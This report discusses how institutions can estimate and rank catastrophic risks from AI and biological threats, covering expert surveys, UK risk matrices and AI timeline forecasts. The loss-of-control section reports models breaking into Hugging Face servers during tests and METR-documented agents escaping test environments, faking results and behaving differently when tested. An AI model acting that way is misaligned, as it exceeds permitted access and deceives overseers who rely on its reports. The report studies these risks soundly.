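MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the study's researchers said nobody should combine its separate risk estimates, because the categories overlap. The researchers also did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. The study therefore does not support the figure of about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) that would follow if each of 18 risks had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years.

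The categories overlap a lot. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Other categories are causes of catastrophes more than kinds of catastrophe. Suppose two companies are racing, regulators fail to keep up, and one company releases a model that pursues its own goals and shuts down power grids across a continent. Experts could reasonably have counted that one disaster under competition, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and misaligned goals.

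The total chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how many separate dangers the 18 categories contain. Six independent dangers at 10% each would give a 47% chance, and three would give 27%. If the experts' figures are right, the total is at least 21.5%, their figure for the highest single risk.

It is unclear whether institutions should take the panel's probabilities at face value. The researchers say the figures summarise expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and nobody can yet check this for the panel. Its estimates may be too high because some participants nominated themselves, and people worried about AI are more likely to do that. Participants also rated their own specialities, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters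 do, as they did in the 2022 tournament.

The averages are also means, so a few very high answers may have pulled them up. Respondents disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. On the other hand, the last round ended in November 2025, so the answers don't account for the models and incidents of 2026.

The researchers still argue that many safety frameworks, including American guidelines for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The comparison is a fair reason to take the risks seriously, but engineers can check their estimates against records of dams that failed. A 10% estimate based on a panel's judgment is much weaker evidence than a 10% failure rate observed in dams.

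### A million deaths or $100 billion

The study's threshold for a catastrophe is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like rights and democracy. The financial threshold is far lower than the one for deaths. At $8.75 million per life, the value Righetti used for epidemics, $100 billion is equivalent to about 11,000 deaths, while a million deaths come to $8.75 trillion, almost 90 times the financial threshold.

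Losses from ordinary crime can add up to $100 billion in a few years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert in that survey expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress was slow. At that rate, cumulative reported losses in the United States alone would pass $100 billion before 2030, though AI would cause only part of them.

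The Delphi question covered harm from each risk over five years, and some experts seem to have added up yearly losses. One wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over the period. It is unclear whether such a total counts as a catastrophe, because the question did not specify a single event.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions". But the experts' answers behind that figure do not separate deaths from financial losses, so it is unclear how much of the one-in-five chance involves any deaths.

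Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how severe an event forecasters are asked about, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026 shows. The institute first asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought there was a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 16 to 18% by then. The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The same panel's estimates for the two events therefore differed by a factor of roughly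 15 to 200, mostly because the second event is so much larger.

Definitions of AI catastrophe also vary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples of catastrophic harm. People in the AI industry often quote a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means extinction to some of them and the collapse of civilisation to others, and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. An institution should find out which meaning a person intended before using their p(doom).

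### Making two estimates comparable

The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks comes to about 4.6% a year if spread evenly over five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median biology expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The first figure is about 15 times the second, but this ratio doesn't show how much more likely AI attacks are, because the two figures measure different things. The AI figure includes malware, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons as well as disease, and it counts financial losses. It leaves out attacks made without AI, which the epidemic figure includes.

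A planner can bring two such figures closer together in six steps:

1. Write out what each figure covers: the kind of event, the smallest harm that counts, the period, the policies assumed, and whether it is a mean or a median.
2. Choose one definition for both, preferably with a single measure of harm. Deaths work well for comparing epidemics with other attacks.
3. Estimate what share of each figure falls within that definition, and drop the rest.
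4. Estimate how many of the remaining events would reach the chosen level of harm.
5. Convert both results to the same period.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible shares and see whether the order changes.

The next table does this for AI-assisted biological attacks that kill more than a million people. The shares are invented, except the one-fifth for epidemics, which comes from the example Righetti gave reviewers, where one in five epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths killed 10 million.

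| Step | Weapons and cyberattacks | Human-caused epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 21% over five years | 0.3% in one year |
| Biological attacks only | 2.1% (one-tenth) | 0.3% (all) |
| With AI help only | 2.1% (all) | 0.15% (half) |
| More than a million deaths | 1.05% (half) | 0.03% (one-fifth) |
| Per year | 0.21% | 0.03% |

The gap has shrunk from a factor of 15 to a factor of seven. If biological attacks made up only a hundredth of the first figure, the converted estimate would be 0.02% a year and the order would reverse. The comparison is also still between a mean from AI specialists and a median from biologists. A conversion like this is a sound basis for ranking two threats only if the order holds across a wide range of assumed shares.

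A department can usually compare threats better by asking specialists a new question. It could ask a dozen of them for the chance that an AI-assisted biological attack kills at least a million people in the next five years, then ask about a cyberattack in exactly the same words. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be about comparable events.

The 2026 survey did this for very large catastrophes. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert expected a 10% chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, and about 30% if progress is slow. These estimates are better evidence for ranking AI high than the Delphi figures, because the threshold and period match. They don't establish that AI ranks above biological threats,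 because an epidemic started with AI's help can belong to both categories. Some respondents found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI because they thought it was becoming so involved in every route to one.

### Loss of control

The Delphi study has no category that matches loss of control exactly. Experts gave the closest one, AI systems pursuing their own goals, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 9% with mitigations. They disagreed about this risk more than about most others. Some thought such harm was implausible with current designs, while others thought it was unlikely but could happen very fast if it began. Chin separates sudden from gradual loss of control. A gradual loss, in which people hand over more and more decisions, may not happen on any particular date, so a yearly probability doesn't describe it well. The Delphi study put much of that danger in a separate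 category, loss of human agency.

For the most severe catastrophes, the 2026 survey's estimate of 0.08 to 1% comes to roughly 0.02 to 0.2% a year. This covers all AI-related catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, so the chance of one from loss of control alone should be lower. In the 2022 tournament, estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% among superforecasters to 0.35% among AI experts.

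A threat that could kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, can have a large expected death toll even if it is unlikely. At a 0.02% chance per year, the expected toll is 160,000 deaths a year. If the true chance were a hundred times smaller, the expected toll would be 1,600. Nobody has a track record of forecasting such events that would help determine which figure is closer to the truth.

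Recent incidents provide more direct evidence of how AI systems behave. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, with their guardrails lowered for the test, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also got into OpenAI's internal systems, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

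In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, identifies two warning signs of loss of control in the Hugging Face case. The system acquired resources without permission and pursued a goal in a way its developers had not intended. The incident was not itself a loss of control, because the operators could still stop the system.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that existing systems can take the first steps towards a loss of control, but the probability of a loss of control cannot be estimated from them. The number of incidents depends on how many tasks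 the agents attempted and how many failures companies disclosed, and 44 failures in a thousand tasks would be a far higher rate than 44 in a billion. It is also unknown how often such a failure would grow into one that people could not stop.

Better investigations would help with the second problem. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review them, with access to the models and their training data. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI engaged METR and another research group, Redwood Research, but METR only briefly reviewed specific questions. Tests can also mislead, because a model may behave worse than the version customers use if its guardrails have been lowered, or better if it can tell it is being tested.

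Developers also publish their own risk ratings. In its June 2026 system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "very low". In the card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic raised its catastrophic risk rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change is informative because a company has little commercial reason to rate its own products as more dangerous.

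A planner cannot calculate expected deaths from a risk described only as "low". If "low" means 1% a year, an event that would kill a million people has an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year, but if it means 0.001%, the expected loss is 10. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) based its argument on experience with earlier models, training incentives and alignment test results. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to release a model, but it does not produce a probability. System cards for public models also leave out some of what companies have built. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the August edition, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of replacing Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

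For now, an institution could record 0.02 to 0.2% a year as a rough range for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, noting that loss of control accounts for only part of that risk. The survey behind that range closed in June, before the Hugging Face incident, so leaning towards the upper end is reasonable. Neither the Delphi study nor the 2026 survey gives a figure for a million deaths, so an institution that needs one should ask specialists.

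## Comparing threats on one scale: risk registers and their errors

After estimating each threat separately, an institution has to compare them. Governments often do this with a risk register, which lists possible emergencies, and a risk matrix, a grid that places each one by its likelihood and impact scores. A matrix lets a minister compare threats as different as a pandemic and a power cut, but it can rank them in the wrong order. These errors tend to place rare, enormous threats too low.

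### How Britain scores its risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out in July. It is the public version of a classified assessment, and its main readers are emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Each risk goes through roughly these steps:

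1. A lead department takes responsibility for the risk, usually the one that already works with the sector. The energy department leads on national power cuts, for example, as the UK government explained in its response to the COVID-19 inquiry.
2. The department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event once it has excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill.
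3. It estimates the chance that the scenario will happen within a set period, and converts this to a likelihood score from 1 to 5. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for attacks.
4. It scores the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), looking at seven areas that include human welfare, the economy and essential services. The most severe consequences drive the overall score.
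5. Experts from industry, charities, universities and government challenge the scenario and the scores.
6. The Cabinet Office, which leads the work, places the risk on the matrix.

A pandemic caused by an unknown disease scores 4 for likelihood, meaning a 5 to 25% chance in five years, and 5 for impact. These scores place it among the highest risks in the register.

The guide counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks among the most significant risks, but groups them together and gives no separate score for a biological attack. The Record reported that the 2023 edition gave a larger attack from this combined group a 1 to 5% chance and a catastrophic impact rating. That figure is little use to someone planning for epidemics, because it also covers weapons such as nerve gas, which doesn't spread from person to person.

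The guide treats AI as something that changes other risks, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, and gives it no place of its own on the matrix. Two of the new entries for 2026 are cyberattacks on data infrastructure and on water infrastructure. Each has a 5 to 25% chance and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

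The government assesses accidents over five years but attacks over two, because malicious threats can change quickly. This is sensible for forecasting, but it makes attacks look less likely than accidents on the same grid. If each has a 1.2% chance of happening in a given year, the accident has a 5.9% chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 2.4% chance over two years and scores 3.

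### A health agency's version

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has applied a similar method to health alone. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), labelled the 2025 edition but published in June 2026, covers 22 risks over the next five years, from pandemic influenza to heatwaves. Its likelihood bands match the national register's.

| Score | Chance within the period | Impact | Deaths (UKHSA) |
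|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 0–40 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 41–200 |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 201–1,000 |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 1,001–5,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 5,000 |

In the national register, fewer deaths are enough for the same impact score, so the two documents can score the same scenario differently. The register's "moderate" band stops at 200 deaths, and in the 2023 edition "catastrophic" began at just over 1,000, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*.

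UKHSA also averages its measures of harm. An outbreak that scored 5 on deaths and 2 on each of two other measures would average 3, even though it killed more than 5,000 people. In the national register, the deaths would count for much more. Averaging suits a hospital manager who wants to know how much disruption to expect, but it is a poor way to find the deadliest threats.

The agency left out "disease X", the unknown disease behind the national register's pandemic scenario, because it did not think its method suited an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects such a disease to resemble one of the scenarios it included. None of the agency's 22 risks is a laboratory accident or a deliberate release, so a health department that copied the list would cover only one of the four biological threats.

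UKHSA shows how confident it is in each score with arrows on the risk matrix, which extend by one band when confidence is moderate and by two when it is low. A likelihood score of 3 with low confidence could therefore cover anything from under 0.2% to over 25%. The arrows reflect the uncertainty about most threats better than a single dot would.

### What can go wrong in a matrix

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox is the best-known critic of these grids. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%.

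One problem is poor resolution. Britain's register puts 87 risks into 25 cells, so some must tie. Cox also described "range compression", in which very different risks receive the same rating. On UKHSA's scale, a 1% chance of 201 deaths and a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths both score 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, although the first has an expected loss of about 2 deaths and the second 50.

Small differences can also look large. Righetti's estimate for a pandemic the size of COVID-19 was 1% a year, or 4.9% over five years, which would score 3. At 1.1% a year it would score 4, but no one can estimate the probability of a pandemic that precisely.

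A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a simple grid counts a likelihood above 50% as high and a toll above 50 deaths as high. A 60% chance of 10 deaths is high only on likelihood, so it rates "medium". A 40% chance of 40 deaths is low on both, so it rates "low", even though its expected loss is 16 deaths and the first risk's is 6. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequent events are mild and severe ones are rare, as is true of most disasters.

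### Two million deaths or 900

People often turn a matrix into a ranking by multiplying the two scores. The table does this for two invented threats, using the national register's bands.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over five years | 0.9% | 20% |
| Deaths if it happens | 2 million | 900 |
| Likelihood score | 2 | 4 |
| Impact score | 5 | 4 |
| Scores multiplied | 10 | 16 |
| Expected deaths over five years | 18,000 | 180 |

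Threat B scores well above threat A, although threat A's expected loss is 100 times as high. Threat B's impact score of 4 assumes that the top band still begins at about 1,000 deaths, as it did in 2023. On UKHSA's bands, threat B would score 3 for impact and 12 in total, still more than threat A.

Each step up the likelihood scale stands for a chance about five times as large, and each step up UKHSA's scale of deaths, after the first, stands for about five times as many deaths. Adding such scores therefore corresponds to multiplying the likelihood by the number of deaths. Multiplying the scores corresponds to nothing useful, and it favours middling risks. A risk that scores 3 and 3 gets 9, while one that scores 1 and 5 gets 5, even if their expected losses are about the same.

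Adding the scores does not fix the example, because threat A would get 7 and threat B 8. The other mistake is the open-ended top band, which gives two million deaths the same score as 2,000. If the bands continued upwards in fivefold steps, two million deaths would score 9, and threat A would total 11 to threat B's 8. That three-point gap represents a factor of 125 (5 × 5 × 5), which is close to the true ratio of 100.

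The open top band is the most serious flaw when ranking catastrophic threats. Nearly all of them fall into it, because "catastrophic" in the register begins far below the million deaths in the Delphi study of AI risks. Progress within the band also goes unrecorded. If a stockpile of treatments cut a pandemic's death toll from 800,000 to 80,000, the impact score would still be 5, and a minister looking only at the matrix would see no benefit.

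The reasonable worst case leaves out even more of the danger, because it excludes highly unlikely extremes. In the epidemic that Righetti asked reviewers to imagine, the least likely outcome accounted for more than 90% of the expected deaths. A department could reasonably leave that outcome out of its scenario, since hospitals can't plan for every extreme, but it should not use the same scenario to estimate expected loss.

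### Is a matrix only for discussion?

Defenders of matrices reply that nobody should do arithmetic with them. A matrix gets departments to describe their risks in the same terms and argue about the differences. The Cabinet Office's 2023 *Risk assessment methodology* describes the five-point scale as a way to compare like with like and help people visualise risks. Much of what Britain does with the register also does not require an exact ranking of risks. The government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeps stockpiles and response teams that would help in several emergencies.

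This is a good defence of drawing a matrix, but it doesn't match how publishers expect people to use one. The 2026 guide says the standard scales let readers "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". UKHSA says its impact scores can inform how resources are allocated. Someone who follows that advice is ranking risks by score, even if they don't multiply the scores.

The scores are also too coarse for deciding how much to spend. Defence Online (2026) reported that the government is backing its new pandemic strategy with about £1 billion of health protection measures. Nobody could tell from scores of 4 and 5 whether that is too little.

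Even as an aid to discussion, a matrix may not work better than plain text. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2022), by Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix did not always help people understand the risks better than text did. People understood the matrix better when its axis labels rose in the same uneven steps as the quantities they represented. Labels that run from 1 to 5 hide those uneven steps. Changing the labels did not affect which measures people preferred, and they still favoured reducing a risk's impact over reducing its likelihood.

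The experiments suggest that a department could easily improve its axes by printing "5–25%" and "201–1,000 deaths" in place of 4 and 3, and by extending the top band by several steps. Readers can then see that two neighbouring columns differ by a factor of five.

### Threats that are small now

A score also depends on how many years ahead the assessment covers. Suppose a threat has a 0.02% chance of happening this year, and that chance doubles every year.

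| Period | Chance of at least one event | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.06% | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.6% | 2 |
| 10 years | 19% | 4 |

An agency that looked two years ahead would give the threat its lowest likelihood score, and might reasonably do nothing about it. If the best defence took six years to build, the agency would probably start too late.

An older version of the rules for Britain's classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, was stricter still. Risks were included only if they had a credible possibility of occurring within two years. In general this meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers had both the intent and the ability. The register now covers the next five years for natural hazards and accidents, which is an improvement, but still only two years for attacks, even though attackers' use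 of AI is among the fastest-changing parts of the problem.

The UK government assesses long-term risks separately. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including the effects of AI, the expansion of engineering biology and changes in cyber threats, but does not score their likelihood or impact. The government argues that probability-based estimates work less well for risks that are lasting and spread through many systems, so its analysts reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another.

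It recommends that organisations do something similar. A group picks several chronic risks, writes short scenarios in which they combine, traces the consequences up to 20 years ahead, and chooses its three most important responses. In one example, criminals use AI to design more ransomware while firms can't hire enough people to defend themselves. A hospital that ran this exercise could well start training security staff earlier than if it relied on a five-year score.

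Chronic risks never appear in the same ranking as acute ones, which is a weakness. A minister can see that a pandemic scores 4 and 5 but has no comparable scores for AI. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, answered that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That classification fits a gradual loss of control but not a sudden one, which would be an emergency.

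To connect the two systems, the 2026 guide requires the department responsible for each risk to show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen it whenever the government updates the register. This should work for cyberattacks and biological attacks, because a department can raise the likelihood of an existing entry. It works less well for loss of control, because the guide names no acute risk for a department to adjust.

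Canada covers near-term and long-term risk in one assessment. Under Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants rate each hazard's effects over the next five years, and a "Future Lens" then shows how the risk is likely to change over 30 years. A planner can therefore see when a threat is small but growing. The forecast for year 30 will often be wrong, but for AI even a rough indication of direction is more useful than none.

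### Two other methods, from RAND

Threats can be compared without a matrix. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, reviews six global threats: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND estimates likelihood and harm only where the evidence allows. For each threat, it also describes the causes, the uncertainties and whether the threat is likely to change over the next ten years.

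Researchers concluded that the overall risk of a global catastrophe had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, RAND reported in its newsletter. They did not expect supervolcanoes, asteroids or comets to contribute to the increase.

The assessment also compares how far each threat would reach and how good the evidence on it is. A matrix hides differences in evidence because it marks every threat with the same kind of dot, even though astronomers can count asteroids and nobody can count past losses of control over AI. However, the assessment does not rank the threats in a single order. This is frustrating for an institution choosing between pandemics and AI, but probably fair, because the two rest on such different kinds of evidence. RAND recommends adapting plans to uncertainties that nobody can resolve, which in practice favours measures that would help under several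 different estimates.

RAND's other method is much narrower. *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), by Adeline Williams and colleagues, sets out a way to score the risks of using AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses. A related RAND project, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, follows an index that rated the AI tools themselves. Of the 57 tools, 13 received a "Red" rating.

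Scores like these can help a research funder decide which projects need extra review, or a developer decide which tool to restrict. To rank AI-enabled biology against natural pandemics, a planner would also need the other quantities in Righetti's model, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack.

Scores for AI systems also go out of date quickly. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether AI models refuse dangerous requests about biology, retested four leading models only weeks after the first run. One model's refusal rate had risen and two had fallen, by between 12 and 28 percentage points. Refusals are only one part of the risk, but a score that depends on them needs a date and a plan for the next test.

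### When a matrix is enough

A matrix is enough for checking that every risk has an owner and a plan, or for choosing which emergencies to rehearse. It is also enough to rank two threats by expected loss when one falls in a higher band than the other for both likelihood and deaths over the same period.

An institution needs to estimate expected loss when one threat is more likely and the other is deadlier, when either falls in an open-ended top band, or when the ranking will decide how to divide money. Most comparisons between AI and biological threats meet at least one of these conditions.

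The register's new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure shows the difference. Suppose the private foundation, which counts lives everywhere, compares it with the human-caused outbreak that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about. On the matrix, the cyberattack scores 4 × 3 = 12. The outbreak has a 0.2% chance a year, or 0.4% over two years, so it scores 2 × 5 = 10 and ranks below the cyberattack.

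Its expected loss, though, is at most 50 deaths over two years (a 25% chance of 200 deaths). If the foundation counts each outbreak as 100,000 deaths, the expected loss from outbreaks is 400 deaths over the same period. But half of the forecasters' first answers lay between 0.005% and 1% a year, which gives a range of 10 to 2,000 deaths, so it is not certain which threat has the larger expected loss.

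The order would reverse if a new forecast put the chance of an outbreak below 0.025% a year, an eighth of the median forecast, because the two expected losses are equal at that point. The foundation can therefore rank the outbreak first and record the 0.025% threshold beside it.

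## Urgency: what cannot wait, and what evidence is worth waiting for

A human-caused outbreak has a larger expected loss than a cyberattack on water infrastructure, so the foundation has a reason to rank the outbreak higher. But it might still make sense for the foundation to work on cyberattacks first. Work on some large threats can wait a year with little added harm, while the best chance to reduce a smaller threat may be gone by then.

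Suppose the foundation can pay for one project this year and another next year. Stockpiling protective equipment now would avert 500 deaths, and waiting until next year to do it would still avert 475. Security advice to water companies would avert 300 deaths now, while the companies are still designing a new control system, but only 30 next year, once they have installed it. Buying the stockpile first would avert 530 deaths in total, while giving the advice first would avert 775. The foundation should therefore start with the advice, even though it addresses the smaller threat.

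The cost of delay is the benefit of starting now minus the benefit of starting later. It is 25 deaths for the stockpile, or 5% of the benefit, and 270 deaths for the advice, or 90%. The cost of delay determines the order only among projects an institution will do eventually. If the foundation could only ever afford one of these two, it should still buy the stockpile, because starting it now would prevent 500 deaths, compared with 300 for the advice.

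### What makes delay costly

The cyber threat from AI may be growing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete by itself. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months (2.8 times growth a year), and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months (almost six times a year), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Two newer models then beat the faster trend. The tests do not measure how AI would perform against companies that defend their systems, so they are better evidence of how fast AI's abilities are growing than of how much damage attackers will do.

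A growing threat is most urgent when the defence against it takes a long time to prepare. Growth alone is a weak reason to hurry. Suppose a threat kills 100 people this year and the number doubles annually, to 1,600 in the fifth year. An action that halves the deaths as soon as it starts would save 1,550 lives over the five years, and waiting a year would lose only 50 of them, about 3%. If the action takes four years to prepare, it can help only in the fifth year, when it would save 800 lives, and waiting a year would lose all 800.

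Safeguards on AI models take a fairly long time to build. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial of 153 novices, writing for METR (2026), thinks that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and recommends that companies build such safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. A filter can also refuse legitimate scientific questions, but early use gives developers time to find and correct those mistakes, which seems better than writing the filter in an emergency.

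Some opportunities to reduce a threat are temporary. A research group that sends a legislature its analysis while a committee is still amending a bill can change the text, but after the vote it may have to wait years for a revision. Security checks are also easier to add to a new kind of laboratory equipment before thousands of laboratories have bought it. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says the window for building preventive infrastructure against AI-assisted biological attacks is open now. The same article describes Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside researchers can probably influence its plans more in its first year than in its fifth.

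People seeking funding often say that the chance to act will soon pass. An institution can test this claim by asking what event will end that chance, and when. If nobody can name the event or the date, the claim deserves little weight.

Finally, some decisions cannot be undone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. If a company instead runs the model on its own computers, it can tighten the safeguards when a later trial shows that the model is more dangerous than expected. METR's article accepts a few months of higher risk in such cases, provided misuse is unlikely, but makes an exception for releases that nobody can reverse.

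### Forecasts of AI's arrival

Lead times matter more if AI is about to become much more capable. A six-year research programme on controlling AI would be of little use if the systems it was meant to control arrived after two years.

Barring a deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027, and give a 35 to 65% chance that it will outdo top experts before 2028. They count the best researchers as replaced when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

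Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Several simple projections of recent trends had AI replacing researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

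Other forecasters also take early dates seriously, though some give them much lower odds.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | The same | About 20% |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, without a slowdown | About 33% |

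The first two figures come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate that Patel introduced as a smaller disagreement than expected. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case. Christiano's figure appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The figures refer to different events, so the third row is not a midpoint between the other two.

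There are good reasons not to plan around 2027 alone. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, relied heavily on an estimate for one company that METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and could not settle why their earlier model had been wrong. Their forecasts also change a lot. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the group pushed its dates back by about four years, to 2031 for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence. By the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence.

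### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have more often predicted AI advances too late than too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A person who expected advances that leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

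Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, which Todd had given a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

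Forecasts of AI's wider effects held up better. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none, though AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected. A planner could reasonably expect AI capabilities to arrive earlier than forecast, but should be slower to assume the same about harm from AI, because harm also depends on what people do with it.

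### Actions that pay under short and long forecasts

An institution does not have to decide whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right if it can find an action that does well either way. In this invented example, the research institute and its funders compare three projects by how many deaths each would prevent if AI overtakes human experts before 2029 and if it does so later.

| Project | Before 2029 | Later | Average at 20% | Average at 50% |
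|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency tests of new models | 900 | 100 | 260 | 500 |
| Six-year research programme | 0 | 600 | 480 | 300 |
| Disease surveillance | 350 | 450 | 430 | 400 |

At Erdil's 20%, the research programme is the best option, and at 50%, the emergency tests are. Surveillance is a close second in both cases, averting 50 fewer deaths than the best option at 20% and 100 fewer at 50%. By comparison, the tests would avert 220 fewer deaths than the research programme at 20%, and the research programme would avert 200 fewer than the tests at 50%. Surveillance is the best of the three at any probability between 30% and about 39%, which is a reasonable range for someone who cannot choose between the forecasters.

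In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz likewise argues that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. He puts the chance of AI replacing top researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Measures that also work against natural outbreaks are good candidates for early action, since those outbreaks can happen however AI develops. In its strategy against biological events at least ten times as large as COVID-19, RAND (2026) recommends nine layers of defence, on the grounds that an attacker can get around any single one. Better detection of outbreaks and faster responses would be useful even if AI stalled, whereas restricting access to the most dangerous AI tools would be most useful if AI advances quickly.

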